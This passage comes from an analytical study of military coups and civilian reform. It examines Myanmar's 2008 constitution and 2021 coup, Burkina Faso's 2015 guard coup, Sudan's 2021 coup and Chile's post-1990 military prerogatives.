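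### What the 2008 constitution secured

The army had ruled Myanmar, directly or indirectly, since 1962, and neither rebels nor the opposition forced it to share power. It issued a constitution in 2008, held a heavily managed election in 2010, and in 2011 handed over to a government led by a retired general, Thein Sein.

The commander-in-chief controlled a quarter of the seats in parliament, just enough to block constitutional amendments. Even a party that won every elected seat would have been one vote short. Ordinary laws needed only a majority, but because the reserved seats counted there too, a party opposed to the army had to win more than two thirds of the elected seats to control parliament, while a party allied with it needed just over a third.

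The commander also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs, and the army picked one of the two vice-presidents. The police came under the home affairs minister. The army ran its own courts and internal affairs. Parliament had only superficial control of the defence budget, and two business groups gave the officers an income of their own.

Myanmar had an eleven-member National Defence and Security Council for emergencies. Six members were the commander, his deputy and people the army had chosen. After consulting the council, the president could declare a state of emergency and transfer all legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander. This procedure came close to a lawful coup, but it required a president willing to declare the emergency.

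### What civilians got round, and what held

The National League for Democracy (NLD), led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won the 2015 election by a landslide. Section 59(f) of the constitution barred her from the presidency because her late husband was British and so are her sons. In 2016 her party used its majority to create a new post, state counsellor, from which she led the government. The officers in parliament were furious and complained of bullying by the majority, but they had other protections and accepted the new post.

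In January 2019 the government took over the General Administration Department from the army. The department runs local government down to some 16,000 urban wards and village tracts. Former officers still staffed it, so the change had less effect than it might have, and the generals did not resist. The NLD also nominated the leaders of the election commission, which a retired general had headed in 2015.

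Suu Kyi avoided convening the security council, although the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, repeatedly demanded a meeting. Her party seems to have feared that a meeting, for instance about the violence in Rakhine state, would lead to a state of emergency and a transfer of power to him.

One of the army's safeguards, the party it had founded, failed mostly because of its own weaknesses rather than anything civilians did. The Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) split into rival camps, never built a mass following, and lost badly in 2015.

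The army itself operated most of the protections that held, such as its seats, ministries and companies. We would expect this from Fearon and Francois's argument that direct control protects officers better than legal wording does. The army also used its right to manage its own affairs to extend Min Aung Hlaing's term, which let him stay until July 2021 instead of retiring at 60.

### The amendments of March 2020

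The NLD tried to change the constitution through the official amendment process. A parliamentary committee collected proposals from all parties but approved only the NLD's, according to International IDEA's *Constitutional Amendment Bills in Myanmar, 27 January 2020* (2020). The NLD's proposals went to parliament as two bills because the constitution has two amendment procedures. Both require the votes of more than 75% of members. Changes to the basic principles and some other sections must also be approved in a referendum by more than half of all eligible voters.

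The text published by ConstitutionNet (2020) would have cut the army's share of seats to 15% in the parliament elected in 2020, 10% in the next one and 5% in the one after that. Although the cuts were phased, the first would have ended the army's veto, because 15% of the seats was too few to block an amendment by itself. The army would then have had to trust later parliaments with everything else.

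The voting took nine days. *The Untouchable Articles in Myanmar's Constitution* (San Yamin Aung, 2020) recorded 404 votes for reducing the army's seats, about 62% of members but some 85 votes short of passing. A proposal to let two thirds of the elected members amend the constitution received about 414 votes. Members also rejected proposals to end the commander's right to take power in an emergency, to repeal Section 59(f) and to remove the immunity of the former junta. Only four of the NLD's 114 proposals passed, all minor, and three of those changed the wording used for disabled officers.

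### From the landslide to 1 February

The NLD won another landslide in November 2020, and the USDP received fewer votes than it had in 2015. The election was flawed, as the authorities cancelled voting in conflict areas of 56 townships, and most Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom the state does not recognise as citizens, could not vote. But the army instead alleged fraud on the voter lists.

No major observer group found mass fraud, according to the findings collected in The Irrawaddy's *Laying Myths About Myanmar’s 2021 Coup to Rest* (2026). The Carter Center visited 234 polling stations and reported that voters could freely express their will in 94% of them. The Asian Network for Free Elections noted some procedural inconsistencies but thought they did not affect the integrity of the vote. The European Union did not send a full mission because of the pandemic, but it praised the high turnout.

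New Mandala's *Behind the coup*, written in the weeks after the takeover, notes that the army affirmed the "successful holding" of the election and initially did not endorse the USDP's complaints. Then, between late November and early January, the army issued dozens of statements about irregularities, and eventually claimed to have found 8.6 million suspicious entries. The conflict monitor ACLED counted at least 45 demonstrations by the army's supporters, which became more violent shortly before the coup.

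The election commission dismissed the complaints, and the Supreme Court was due to consider a case. On 26 January the army's spokesman refused to rule out a coup. Min Aung Hlaing said that if people did not follow the law, the army might have to discard the constitution. Days later the army said the media had misrepresented him, and it promised to abide by the constitution. Negotiations between the two sides broke down in the last days of January.

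Soldiers moved in the early hours of 1 February, when the new parliament was about to convene. They controlled the capital within hours and detained President Win Myint, Suu Kyi and more than 100 lawmakers and activists.

The army presented this as a lawful state of emergency under Sections 417 and 418 of the constitution. Myint Swe, the vice-president the army had chosen, acted as president and transferred all power to Min Aung Hlaing for a year. But only the president can declare such an emergency, after coordinating with the security council, and the army was holding the president. The constitutional scholar Melissa Crouch, quoted in New Mandala, adds that even real election fraud would not obviously be a grave threat to the country. This was a coup by Powell and Thyne's definition. Suu Kyi's refusal to convene the council had blocked the lawful route, but the army took power anyway.

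### Did the generals believe in the fraud?

New Mandala argues that the army probably believed its own claims, and that foreign analysts dismissed them too quickly because they sounded absurd. Its evidence is conversations with people in Myanmar and the consistency of the army's statements. The consistency proves little, since an army that had invented the claims would have repeated them too.

The army did far more than a disputed voter list required. If the generals had wanted a court to examine the lists, they could have demanded a short delay to parliament's opening, but they took emergency powers for a year. They first charged Suu Kyi over unregistered walkie-talkies and Win Myint with breaking pandemic rules by greeting supporters. They later dissolved the NLD.

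Sincere belief in election fraud may still have mattered among lower-ranking officers. A coup needs many officers to carry out orders, and it is easier to arrest elected politicians if you think they stole the election.

### An election the army misread

The Irrawaddy, founded by exiled journalists, argues that the army misjudged voters twice. In 2015 it expected the USDP to win because Thein Sein had opened up the country and seemed popular. In 2020 it expected the NLD to lose because the party appeared to have lost support in the cities and in ethnic minority areas. The army reluctantly accepted the USDP's defeat in 2015 but would not accept another in 2020.

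The column cites no officer who admits to these expectations, but its argument explains why the army accepted a landslide in 2015 and overturned one five years later, which the other accounts do not explain well. In his study of Myanmar as a tutelary regime, written before the coup, Bünte instead thought the army let the USDP lose in 2015 because a defeat did not endanger the army's own position. The two accounts are compatible if the army could tolerate one bad result but had not considered what a series of them would mean.

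The Irrawaddy also rejects the idea that Suu Kyi brought the coup on herself by refusing to talk, or that it grew out of a personal feud. It argues that the speed of the takeover shows careful planning, and the preparations seem to have begun within weeks of the election. The planning is hard to dispute, but the failed talks may still have played a role. Pakistan's officers in 1999 probably had a plan that they would not have used without a trigger, and Myanmar's may have had one too.

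### A commander about to retire

Min Aung Hlaing was required to step down in July 2021, and there were rumours that he wanted to be president. Parliament elects the president, and the army held a quarter of the seats, so he needed the support of a party with just over a third of the elected seats. The USDP won far fewer than that in the 2020 election.

Later events fit a motive of personal ambition well. He remained commander for five years beyond his retirement date and then became president. The Irrawaddy describes the sidelining of his deputy, Soe Win, as part of an apparent purge of more professional soldiers in favour of loyalists. One of those loyalists, the intelligence chief Ye Win Oo, is the new commander-in-chief.

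The timing fits less well. July was not a fixed deadline, since the army had already extended his term once. A second extension might have been harder under an NLD government, but he acted before finding out. If he was worried only about July, he had five more months to act. The coup came on the day the new parliament was due to meet. Once its members had taken their seats and elected a president, hardly anyone would have cared about the voter lists, so the army had to act before then if it wanted to use them as its pretext.

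New Mandala also argues that even if the decision was Min Aung Hlaing's alone, he had to persuade a large group of senior officers. They would all have had an interest in who succeeded him, whatever they thought of his wish to be president.

### If the veto worked, what was there to fear?

New Mandala calls the NLD's threat to the constitution "mostly symbolic". The party had tried and failed to amend the constitution. The army kept 13–14% of the state budget under the NLD. In December 2019 Suu Kyi defended Myanmar at the International Court of Justice against a charge of genocide over the army's campaign in Rakhine state, which had driven about 750,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

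Because the army's share of the seats was fixed, the NLD could not have won enough votes for a future reform attempt to succeed, however large its landslides. The commitment argument therefore works here only if there was another way to reform.

The appointment of the next commander offered a way around the military's veto. The officers in parliament owed their seats to the commander-in-chief and were subject to his discipline, so in practice he controlled their veto. A commander who favoured reform could have ordered them to vote for it. Formally, the president appointed the commander with the approval of the security council. It is plausible, according to New Mandala, that Suu Kyi was waiting for Min Aung Hlaing to retire so she could propose a more reform-minded general. She would have lost against a united army, which had six of the council's eleven votes. But she needed only one of the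 six to change sides, and any general who hoped for the job had a reason to listen to her.

The government could also have kept working around the constitution. It had needed only an ordinary law to create the state counsellor post, and it had taken over the administration department by reorganising ministries. Each step was too small to justify a coup, and Fearon and Francois think new governments erode an army's guarantees through such steps. In the reference article *Myanmar*, Bünte (2021) says the army felt "increasingly threatened and humiliated" as civilians destroyed the guardrails that protected its core interests.

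This is slightly at odds with his study from before the coup. In it he described many of the same safeguards and the same erosion, but found that the army had learned over time to live with competition. He also judged that the risk of a coup remained high, because the army was politicised and both the regime's legitimacy and civil society were weak. No further safeguard failed between the two texts, so his greater emphasis on humiliation in the later one may partly reflect hindsight.

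The chance of reform by either route was probably small. In the earlier worked example, a coup with a 0.7 chance of success became worthwhile once reform had about a one-in-fourteen chance each period. An army that could take the capital in a few hours might have put its chances higher. At 0.9, the coup becomes worthwhile once reform has only about a one-in-500 chance each period, so even a very unlikely reform can be enough of a threat when the coup looks nearly certain to succeed.

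But that result assumes that a successful coup is worth 110, slightly more than undisturbed tutelage, and a regime that must fight much of its own population is worth less than that. If success were worth 60, a coup with a 0.9 chance of success would make sense only if officers put the chance of reform above one in three each period. Nothing the NLD had achieved in five years justified an estimate that high. So the generals' most serious error may have been misjudging the aftermath of the coup, whatever they thought of the NLD.

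Fearon and Francois's view that the army expected to lose its capacity for a coup is harder to support. The NLD had not interfered with the army's troops, weapons or chain of command, and the army showed no sign of declining strength when it took over. A new commander might eventually have changed that, so the succession is again the most likely point at which the army could have lost control. As in Pakistan, the reserved domain that mattered was probably the choice of the army's leader. But the evidence is circumstantial and is not enough to separate the army's interest in the succession from Min Aung Hlaing's interest in not being replaced.

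### Civil war and an election without the opposition

Mass protests followed the coup, and the army's repression led to a civil war. Armed resistance groups and ethnic armies made large gains in the first years. By 2026 the army had contained them, helped by divisions among its opponents and by outside pressure on the Three Brotherhood Alliance, a group of ethnic armies, to give back territory. The fighting continues. According to *Myanmar Forecast July 2026* (2026), the Myanmar Internet Project counted 520 air attacks between April and June 2026, which killed 314 people.

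The army held elections in three rounds in December 2025 and January 2026. International IDEA's *Myanmar's Fragmented Future* reports that voting took place in 236 army-controlled townships out of the country's 330. The USDP won 232 of 263 contested seats in the lower house and 109 of 157 in the upper. DW reports that the authorities shut out anti-junta parties and effectively made it a crime to criticise the election, while Suu Kyi, aged 80, was serving a 27-year sentence. The United Nations and Western governments said the vote was neither free nor fair.

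Min Aung Hlaing became president in April 2026. He also created a five-member Union Consultative Council, which DW describes as one of several new mechanisms to keep a nominally civilian government from diluting the army's authority. In September he joined the USDP, according to DVB's *Min Aung Hlaing joins Union Solidarity and Development Party* (2026). Foreign recognition has been slower. DVB's *Myanmar regime excluded from 49th ASEAN Summit* (2026) reports that the Southeast Asian bloc kept his government out of its November meeting despite a diplomatic campaign.

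The arrangement resembles that of 2010, when the USDP also won a sweeping victory in a limited election. IISS's *War by other means* argues that this makes the new transition a considerable risk for the army, because elections and parliamentary politics tend to produce results it cannot fully control. For now, there is no NLD to benefit from such results. The Irrawaddy expects any change at the top to come from inside the army.

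### What the November 2026 motion would change

In early July 2026 Min Aung Hlaing asked parliament to act on 43 proposed changes to the constitution. The army's peace negotiators and a group of political parties had agreed on them. In March a party leader had told CNI News that he expected few objections from the officers in parliament (*43 points agreed between NSPNC and political parties could be prioritized*, 2026).

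On 5 November a member from Bago Region, Zin Min Htet, moved that parliament form a joint committee to study the 43 points and earlier peace accords, and to draft a bill. The motion passed without opposition, but it does not change the constitution. In DVB's Burmese-language report of 6 November 2026, Zin Min Htet explains that this is not yet the amendment stage.

The same report lists the sections on the agenda, which makes it possible to compare them with what the NLD wanted in 2020.

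| Army prerogative | NLD proposal, 2020 | The 43 points, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the seats (Section 14) | Cut in stages to 5% | Not on the list |
| Veto over amendments (Section 436) | Let two thirds of elected members decide | Not on the list |
| Commander's right to take power in an emergency (Section 40(c)) | End it | Not on the list |
| Command of all armed forces, including the police (Section 338) | Repeal | Not on the list |
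| Ban on presidents with foreign relatives (Section 59(f)) | Repeal | Not on the list |

The list also omits Sections 417 and 418, which the army cited in 2021, and Section 20(b), which lets the army run its own affairs. It includes Section 20(a), but that section only describes the army as the country's sole patriotic defence force.

Parliament has not published the draft amendments, so most of what we know about them comes from leaks. According to EU SEE's *Junta proposes 43 constitutional amendments to systematically consolidate military power* (2026), they would extend the ban on foreign relatives to central government ministers and to the chief ministers of states and regions. The terms of the election commission and the constitutional tribunal would increase from five years to ten. The Supreme Court would be able to hear appeals against the commission's decisions, which would have been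 useful to the USDP in 2020.

According to the leaks, Section 342 would also change so that the president could appoint a new commander-in-chief only when the post was vacant. A future civilian president would then have no obvious way to replace a commander in office. Pakistan's 2025 amendment gives its army chief similar protection. The change is an odd one for Min Aung Hlaing to want, because he would be the first president it restricted. He may trust the man he has just promoted more than he trusts whoever might follow him as president. IMNA's *Constitutional Amendments Planned to Strengthen Military Rule* (2026) mentions unverified reports of the opposite plan, which would weaken the commander and let the president stay in power indefinitely.

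Section 64, which bars a sitting president from taking part in party activities, is also on the list. The rule restricts the current president, who has just joined the USDP, but the proposed wording is not public.

Some parties hoped for more. Ko Ko Gyi, a party leader who now sits on one of the government's advisory bodies, said after talks in January 2025 that there was agreement to describe the country as a union based on democracy and federalism. The ethnic parties' main practical demand was for state and regional parliaments to choose their chief ministers, whom the president now appoints. CNI News' *No agreement reached yet on Section 261* describes this as unresolved, and the leaked points omit it. A leader of the Karenni National Progressive Party, an ethnic opposition group, told IMNA that what the army calls federalism is only a limited delegation of power from the centre.

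The government should have enough votes in parliament, because the army and the USDP together hold about 86% of the seats. But 16 of the 43 points, including the one on federalism, also need the approval of more than half of all eligible voters in a national referendum. The government may find that harder to arrange, because 94 townships had no voting at the last election.

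## Burkina Faso 2015 and Sudan 2021: coups shortly before a known deadline

Civilians in Burkina Faso and Sudan had put the threat to the military's power in writing, whereas in Myanmar the threat to the army's veto was mostly about who might command the army next. In September 2015, an official commission advised Burkina Faso's interim government to break up the presidential guard. Sudan's interim constitution required the generals to hand over the chair of the country's highest body in 2021. Soldiers seized power before either change took place. If a closing window (a period after which a coup would be harder or impossible) drives officers to act, the effect should be easiest to see in these two cases.

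### The guard in Burkina Faso

Blaise Compaoré ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years, until an uprising drove him out in October 2014 as he tried to extend his time in office. He left behind the Presidential Security Regiment, a guard of 1,200 to 1,300 soldiers in a military of roughly 10,000. According to Crisis Group's *Burkina Faso’s Troubled Legacy of Dictatorship* (2015), the regiment had most of the country's weapons, better material benefits than the rest of the army and a base just behind the presidential palace. Some of its members had reportedly carried out political killings in the 1990s.

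An interim government under President Michel Kafando was to run the country until elections on 11 October 2015. Parties and civic groups wanted it to dissolve the guard, and by February *Unloved but unyielding* (2015) was warning that the guard could derail the transition. The prime minister, Yacouba Isaac Zida, a former commander in the guard, planned only to reduce its size and pay, but it tried to force him to resign. Disputes over the guard's future caused increasingly serious crises in December 2014, February 2015 and July 2015, each of which ended in a compromise. In July the rest of the military joined the demand for Zida's resignation.

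These lesser instruments gave the guard time but made its position worse. Reuters' *Burkina Faso presidential guard should be disbanded, panel says* (2015) reports that the guard's interference led to protests and a call by the authorities for a review of its role. By resisting a pay cut, the guard had helped bring about a proposal to disband it.

The reform commission delivered that proposal on Monday 14 September. It called the guard "an army within an army" and wanted to redeploy its members as part of a wider military reform, leaving special units of police and gendarmes to protect the president. No date had been set, and Reuters expected the decision to wait until after the election.

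### A week in power

On 16 September guardsmen stormed the cabinet room and took Kafando, Zida and others captive. The next day an officer announced on television that a new council had ended the transition. General Gilbert Diendéré, formerly Compaoré's personal military chief of staff, led the council. He told Reuters that the proposal to dismantle the guard had triggered the coup.

Crisis Group pointed out on 18 September that the guard could not hold the whole country alone, and the guard found few allies. Crowds gathered in the capital despite live fire, and in other cities people ignored the curfew and burned the houses of the coup's supporters. On 21 September army units from the provinces moved on the capital to disarm the guard. Assanvo (2015) says in *Is Burkina Faso out of the woods?* that this move shifted the balance of power significantly. That night the two sides signed an agreement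 to avoid a battle, with the help of the Mogho Naba, the traditional ruler of the Mossi people.

The regional bloc ECOWAS was less consistent. In a draft of 20 September, its mediators offered the plotters an amnesty, which outraged most of the population. Two days later its heads of state told the guard to disarm, and Kafando returned to office on 23 September. The coup is a borderline case under Powell and Thyne's rule that a successful coup must last seven days.

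The army's march probably decided the outcome, but the protests may have influenced the army. The army had sided with the guard in July, and its generals had their own privileges to protect. By September, the generals would have had to defend the guard against crowds whose demands many younger soldiers shared. Diendéré later said of the coup, "We knew the people were not in favour of it" (Citi FM, 2015).

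The restored cabinet dissolved the guard on 25 September. Ecofin Agency remarks that the authorities had not dared to do so before. Some guardsmen resisted disarmament and asked for guarantees of their safety. On 29 September the army stormed their barracks and they surrendered, DW reported. Amnesty International (2015) found that the guard had killed 14 unarmed protesters and bystanders. By mid-October Diendéré faced charges including murder, and other members of the guard were joining the regular army, much as the commission had proposed.

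The guard's coup seems less reckless given what happened to its members. In the earlier worked example, a failed coup left the officers with nothing, and those certain to lose their position needed a 0.42 chance of success to justify a coup. If failure leaves them as well off as reform would have, they need only about 0.09. Ordinary guardsmen were close to this second case, but Diendéré was not, so the loss of the unit does not fully explain his decision.

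He had other motives. An electoral code adopted in April 2015 had excluded many of Compaoré's allies, and Diendéré's wife was among the candidates the authorities rejected. Investigators were also looking into the 1987 murder of President Thomas Sankara. They had reportedly indicted a few officers of the guard, and the autopsy results were due on 17 September. Crisis Group saw the coup as a joint operation by the guard and Compaoré's party. Diendéré had reason to stress the threat to the guard when he spoke to Reuters, since other soldiers might sympathise more with the guard than with a former ruling party.

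### Sudan's handover and its three dates

Sudan's generals removed the dictator Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, after months of protest, and at first refused to share power. In June soldiers killed at least 120 protesters. International condemnation helped push the generals into a joint government with the Forces of Freedom and Change, the coalition behind the protests.

The two sides set out the terms in a constitutional charter in August 2019. A Sovereignty Council of five officers and six civilians would act as head of state during a 39-month transition. An officer would chair it for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18. International IDEA's *Draft Constitutional Charter for the 2019 Transitional Period* (2019) is a translation of the version signed on 4 August, which left the day and month of the handover blank. The final text set the handover for 17 May 2021.

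In October 2020, the government signed a peace agreement in Juba with several rebel movements. The agreement gave them three seats on the council and restarted the 39-month transition, but it did not mention the council's chair. The amended charter, in Constitute Project's *Sudan 2019 (rev. 2020)* (2019), therefore restarts the transition in Article 7 but keeps 17 May 2021 in Article 11 as the date for a civilian to take over the chair.

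That day passed with General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan still chairing the Sovereign Council. The handover date was still unsettled in late September, a month before the coup, according to Reuters' *Sudan needs new date for civilian leadership handover* (2021). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Needs New Date for Civilian Leadership Handover, Says Sovereign Council Member* (2021) reports that Mohamed al-Faki Suleiman, a civilian council member, favoured November, while restarting the transition timetable would have put the handover in July 2022. The date of 17 November, which ADF (2021) treats as agreed, was only the one some civilians wanted.

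### What the generals stood to lose

A civilian chair would not have put civilians in command of the army. The charter left military reform to the military and let the officers nominate the defence and interior ministers. The council decided by consensus or a two-thirds majority, so five officers among fourteen members could still block decisions. But many appointments that needed the council's signature took effect after fifteen days unless the council gave reasons for refusing, and the officers alone did not have the votes to refuse.

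The charter gave the generals little protection once they left. It ordered an independent investigation of the June 2019 killings and removed time limits on prosecuting war crimes and financial corruption. A transitional legislature, which did not yet exist, would be able to lift a council member's immunity by a simple majority. The officers on the council could not stand in the next election. *After the Coup, Restoring Sudan's Transition* (Horner 2021) describes generals who feared that a civilian chair would erode their powers and that some of them might soon face charges.

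They also feared for their businesses, which covered large parts of agriculture and industry, though this threat was less advanced. RUSI's *Redux or Revolution?* reports that civilian regulators never really controlled the military's firms or saw their books. In March 2021 the government announced it would transfer the civil arm of the main defence conglomerate to the finance ministry, but little seems to have happened before the coup. Cartier, Kahan and Zukin (2022) treat money and impunity as parts of one motive, because control of the economy helped the people behind the coup evade justice.

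On 25 October 2021 soldiers detained the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, and other civilian leaders. Burhan said he was preventing civil strife. The United Nations' *Situation in the Sudan* (2021) does describe disorder, including a failed coup on 21 September, a split in the civilian coalition and a blockade of the Red Sea ports that disrupted supplies of fuel, wheat and medicine. But some of the disorder suited the generals. The protesters at the ports were calling for a military takeover. In the week after the coup, scarce goods suddenly reappeared and sugar and wheat prices fell, which suggested to Horner that the authorities were flooding the market to placate the public.

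Burhan froze the committee that was dismantling Bashir's power structure and recovering public funds. On 11 November, six days before the handover date some civilians had wanted, he named himself chair of a new council. He kept the former rebels in their seats and replaced the other civilians. The Juba agreement had thus given him an argument for delay and partners who did not depend on the protest movement.

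### From the coup to the war

Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was Burhan's deputy on the new council. He led the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force with roots in Darfur. The charter placed the RSF under the army's general commander, but it remained a separate force governed by its own law. In June 2021 the two forces quarrelled over whether to form a single chain of command under Burhan, and both reinforced their garrisons in Khartoum.

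Hamdok returned in November 2021 under a deal that promised a unified army, but he resigned within weeks. A framework agreement in December 2022 again promised civilian government and the merger of the RSF into the army. The army wanted to complete the merger in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. War broke out between them on 15 April 2023.

After refusing to let civilians take authority from them, the generals were trying to take it from the RSF. Hemedti faced a commitment problem much like the army's own, because once his troops were under Burhan's command, he would have had no way to enforce any promise about his rank, his men or his businesses. Burhan had reason to worry about what a separate army might become in ten years. These concerns help explain why the length of the merger mattered so much, though they don't establish who fired first or why the fighting began that week.

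The war continues. allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026) reports that the RSF holds most of Darfur, that the army is trying to push into the region, and that Burhan has ruled out negotiations. The United States wants a 90-day humanitarian truce, but Burhan insists that the RSF first leave the cities and gather in designated areas. The Jerusalem Post's *RSF must withdraw from Sudan under US's peace plan, Sudan army says* reports that this demand has repeatedly obstructed peace efforts. In November 2026 the RSF's political coalition, Tasis, was seeking a place in talks in Addis Ababa. *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality* (Diarra, 2026) reports that Tasis told five international bodies there to stay neutral.

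In allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), Sergey Eledinov uses an argument by the political scientist Barbara Walter to explain the impasse. She argues that an armed group's weapons are its only guarantee that the other side will honour a deal, so civil wars rarely end in a settlement unless an outside power guarantees it. In Sudan, the guarantee would also have to cover the former rebels and militias fighting alongside each side, because a deal signed by the two commanders would not bind them.

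### How much the timing shows

Both coups came close to an important date, but each country had several to choose from.

| Event | Date | Distance from the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso: commission proposes breaking up the guard | 14 September 2015 | 2 days before |
| Burkina Faso: Sankara autopsy results due | 17 September 2015 | 1 day after |
| Burkina Faso: elections due | 11 October 2015 | 25 days after |
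| Sudan: handover due under the charter's printed date | 17 May 2021 | 5 months before |
| Sudan: failed coup | 21 September 2021 | 34 days before |
| Sudan: handover date that some civilians wanted | 17 November 2021 | 23 days after |
| Sudan: handover date if the clock restarted | 3 July 2022 | 8 months after |

In Burkina Faso, the election is the most plausible deadline behind the coup. After the election, the guard would have faced a government with a popular mandate, and Compaoré's party would have been shut out. The guard could see from the commission's proposal what that government might do. But the coup came only two days after the proposal, and Crisis Group thought it was well prepared, so the proposal may have triggered an existing plan. The autopsy could explain the timing equally well.

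Sudan is weaker evidence for a deadline effect than it first appears. When the handover came due in May 2021, the generals stayed without needing a coup. They also had a good legal case for keeping the chair until July 2022. Sudan's justice minister at the time, who favoured civilian rule, later reached the same conclusion in Just Security's *A Transitional Period Constitutional Question in Sudan*. He writes that the military leaders would not seriously discuss the law and that no interpretation of it could have stopped them. If they had wanted only eight more months, they would presumably have made the legal case for them, so they seem to have wanted to avoid the handover altogether. By October, civilians were no longer willing to leave the matter unresolved.

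The comparison also leaves out transitions in which soldiers gave up power on the agreed day, so we cannot estimate from these two coups how often deadlines lead to coups.

These cases also provide little evidence about whether settled tutelage is stable. Both governments were interim and unelected, so the armed forces were not, strictly speaking, holding reserved domains against elected officials. Sudan's generals held the position of head of state themselves, and Burkina's guard was a single unit that much of the army resented. Early in a transition, everyone expects the rules to change soon, and soldiers have not had long to learn what civilians will leave alone. The chance of reform is therefore unusually high from the start.

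### Did announcing the change provoke the coups?

Secrecy would probably not have prevented either coup. Burkina Faso's guard had heard demands for its dissolution for almost a year and had reacted to much smaller cuts. Sudan's generals had signed the charter that required them to step down. In both countries the prospect of losing power seems to have been the motive, while the deadline influenced the timing. In Burkina Faso, the commission's report may have affected more than the timing, because it turned a popular demand into official advice while the guard still had its weapons behind the palace.

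A date also helps civilians, because their supporters and foreign donors can insist on it. The charter's contradictory dates gave the generals an excuse to delay without making them feel any safer.

Delaying disarmament is also risky. De Bruin's *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings* describes how President João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau stalled on disarming his presidential guard after a peace agreement in 1998. Former rebels who had joined the government then overthrew him. In Burkina Faso, the authorities finally dissolved the guard when the regular army was in the capital and ready to disarm it. They also announced this decision openly, but by then the guard had little chance of staging another coup. About thirty former guardsmen planned attacks on the presidential residence, a barracks and a prison in October 2016, but failed.

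## Chile after 1990 and Turkey after 1997: challenges without a successful coup

In every case discussed so far, soldiers overthrew a government, if only for a week, so these cases cannot show how often civilians take authority back without provoking a coup. Chile's elected governments removed most of their army's protections between 1990 and 2005, and nobody attempted a coup. Turkey's government did much the same between 2003 and 2013. Some Turkish officers attempted a coup in 2016, but it failed by the next morning, and they were probably not trying to restore what the army had lost.

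### What Pinochet kept

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile's 1973 coup and lost a plebiscite on his continued rule in 1988. In March 1990 he handed the presidency to Patricio Aylwin, a Christian Democrat who led a coalition of centre and left parties. Aylwin had asked him to also give up command of the army, but Pinochet refused, and the law entitled him to keep that post for eight more years.

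Valenzuela, writing in the same year, listed what else the armed forces had secured. They drew much of their income automatically from copper sales, and that income could not fall below its 1989 level in real terms. Elected officials had almost no say over promotions or even which officers served abroad. They could not change military doctrine or what the academies taught, and officers alone controlled military intelligence. An amnesty law shielded officers from prosecution for human rights abuses.

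Nine appointed senators protected these arrangements in Congress. Valenzuela classes the appointed seats as an unfair electoral rule, not a reserved domain, but they made the reserved domains hard to abolish. The main conservative alliance had won about a third of the Senate vote, and the appointed senators gave the right a majority that could block laws and constitutional amendments.

Martínez Sarrasague (2008), in *Subordinación militar al poder civil y “enclaves autoritarios” en Chile*, adds that the copper law gave the armed forces a tenth of the state copper company's annual income. The president could dismiss a commander only with the support of the National Security Council, where the commanders and the police chief held half the seats.

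### What the shows of force obtained

In October 1990 the lower house of Congress began investigating cheques that the army had paid to Pinochet's son for a company. Pinochet was already considering a negotiated retirement. On 19 December his envoy, General Jorge Ballerino, met the defence minister, Patricio Rojas, who demanded that Pinochet resign at once. That evening Pinochet called every soldier in the country to barracks.

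Weeks (2000), in *The Long Road to Civilian Supremacy over the Military*, writes that the government had no idea what the army intended. Argentina had put down a military revolt sixteen days earlier. The army called its action an exercise in "security, readiness and coordination". Ballerino then bypassed Rojas and negotiated privately with another minister, Enrique Correa. They agreed that the congressional report would clear Pinochet of any knowledge of wrongdoing and that he would not have to testify. The case went to state lawyers, and both sides expected them to take years over it.

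On 28 May 1993, while Aylwin was in Europe, a newspaper with ties to the government reported that the cheque case was open again. Pinochet thought this broke the earlier deal. His generals met in their headquarters across from the presidential palace, while about forty commandos stood outside with automatic rifles and bazookas. Ministers again negotiated with Ballerino. Members of the government visited the judge, who within days declared the case outside his jurisdiction. The defence ministry official responsible for the army left his post the next month. A working group began arranging for officers to testify in private in human rights cases. But Rojas kept his job, and the army did not get the new amnesty it reportedly wanted.

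Weeks concludes that the army learned it could gain by ignoring the proper channels. But an internal analysis by Aylwin's staff dated 5 June 1993, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *La "Manifestación" del Ejército* (1993), called the show of force counterproductive. For the first time since 1990, the army had tried to change the political situation and found itself isolated. The larger conservative party condemned its methods, the other services did not join in, and only one appointed senator defended it.

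These officials were assessing their own government's handling of the crisis, so they had a reason to judge it favorably. Weeks is more convincing on what the army gained that month, but the officials recognized that, over the longer term, each show of force made conservative politicians less willing to defend the army's privileges, which it could not keep without their votes.

In 1995 the government again made progress while making concessions to the army. The Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Manuel Contreras, the retired general who had run Pinochet's secret police, for a 1976 murder in Washington. The army kept Contreras out of prison for more than four months before he went to jail. In that time President Eduardo Frei, Aylwin's successor, ended the cheque investigation for good, raised army pay by 8% and let soldiers help guard the prison.

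### Why the army stopped there

The simplest explanation is that threats were working. An army that could stop an investigation by calling its men to barracks had little reason to risk governing again. Congress also protected the army by not passing Aylwin's bill to recover the power to remove commanders.

Even so, the officers had reason to worry by 1993. In the presidential staff's account, the reform of promotions and retirements had seemed to have no chance of passing at the end of 1992. Aylwin revived it in April by dropping the part on promotions and asking only for the power to retire officers, which some conservatives could accept. Relations between those conservatives and the army had worsened after an army captain took part in tapping the telephone of one of their senators, Sebastián Piñera. Three senators from Piñera's party had helped remove a Supreme Court judge whom the army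 considered reliable. The court had also ruled that the amnesty did not cover kidnapping, because the crime continues as long as the victim is missing.

The 1993 show of force fits the commitment argument, which predicts trouble when reform becomes more likely. The cheque case triggered it, but in the analysis these earlier defeats were the deeper cause. The argument does not by itself explain why the response was forty men with berets and bazookas instead of a coup.

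The political scientist Wendy Hunter, whose work Martínez Sarrasague uses, offers one answer. She compares civilians and officers to drivers in a game of chicken, each trying to make the other swerve while both want to avoid a crash. Civilians put the survival of democracy ahead of quick reform. Officers wanted to rebuild their reputation, which another coup would have ruined. It would also have destroyed the constitution, which the army regarded as one of its main achievements.

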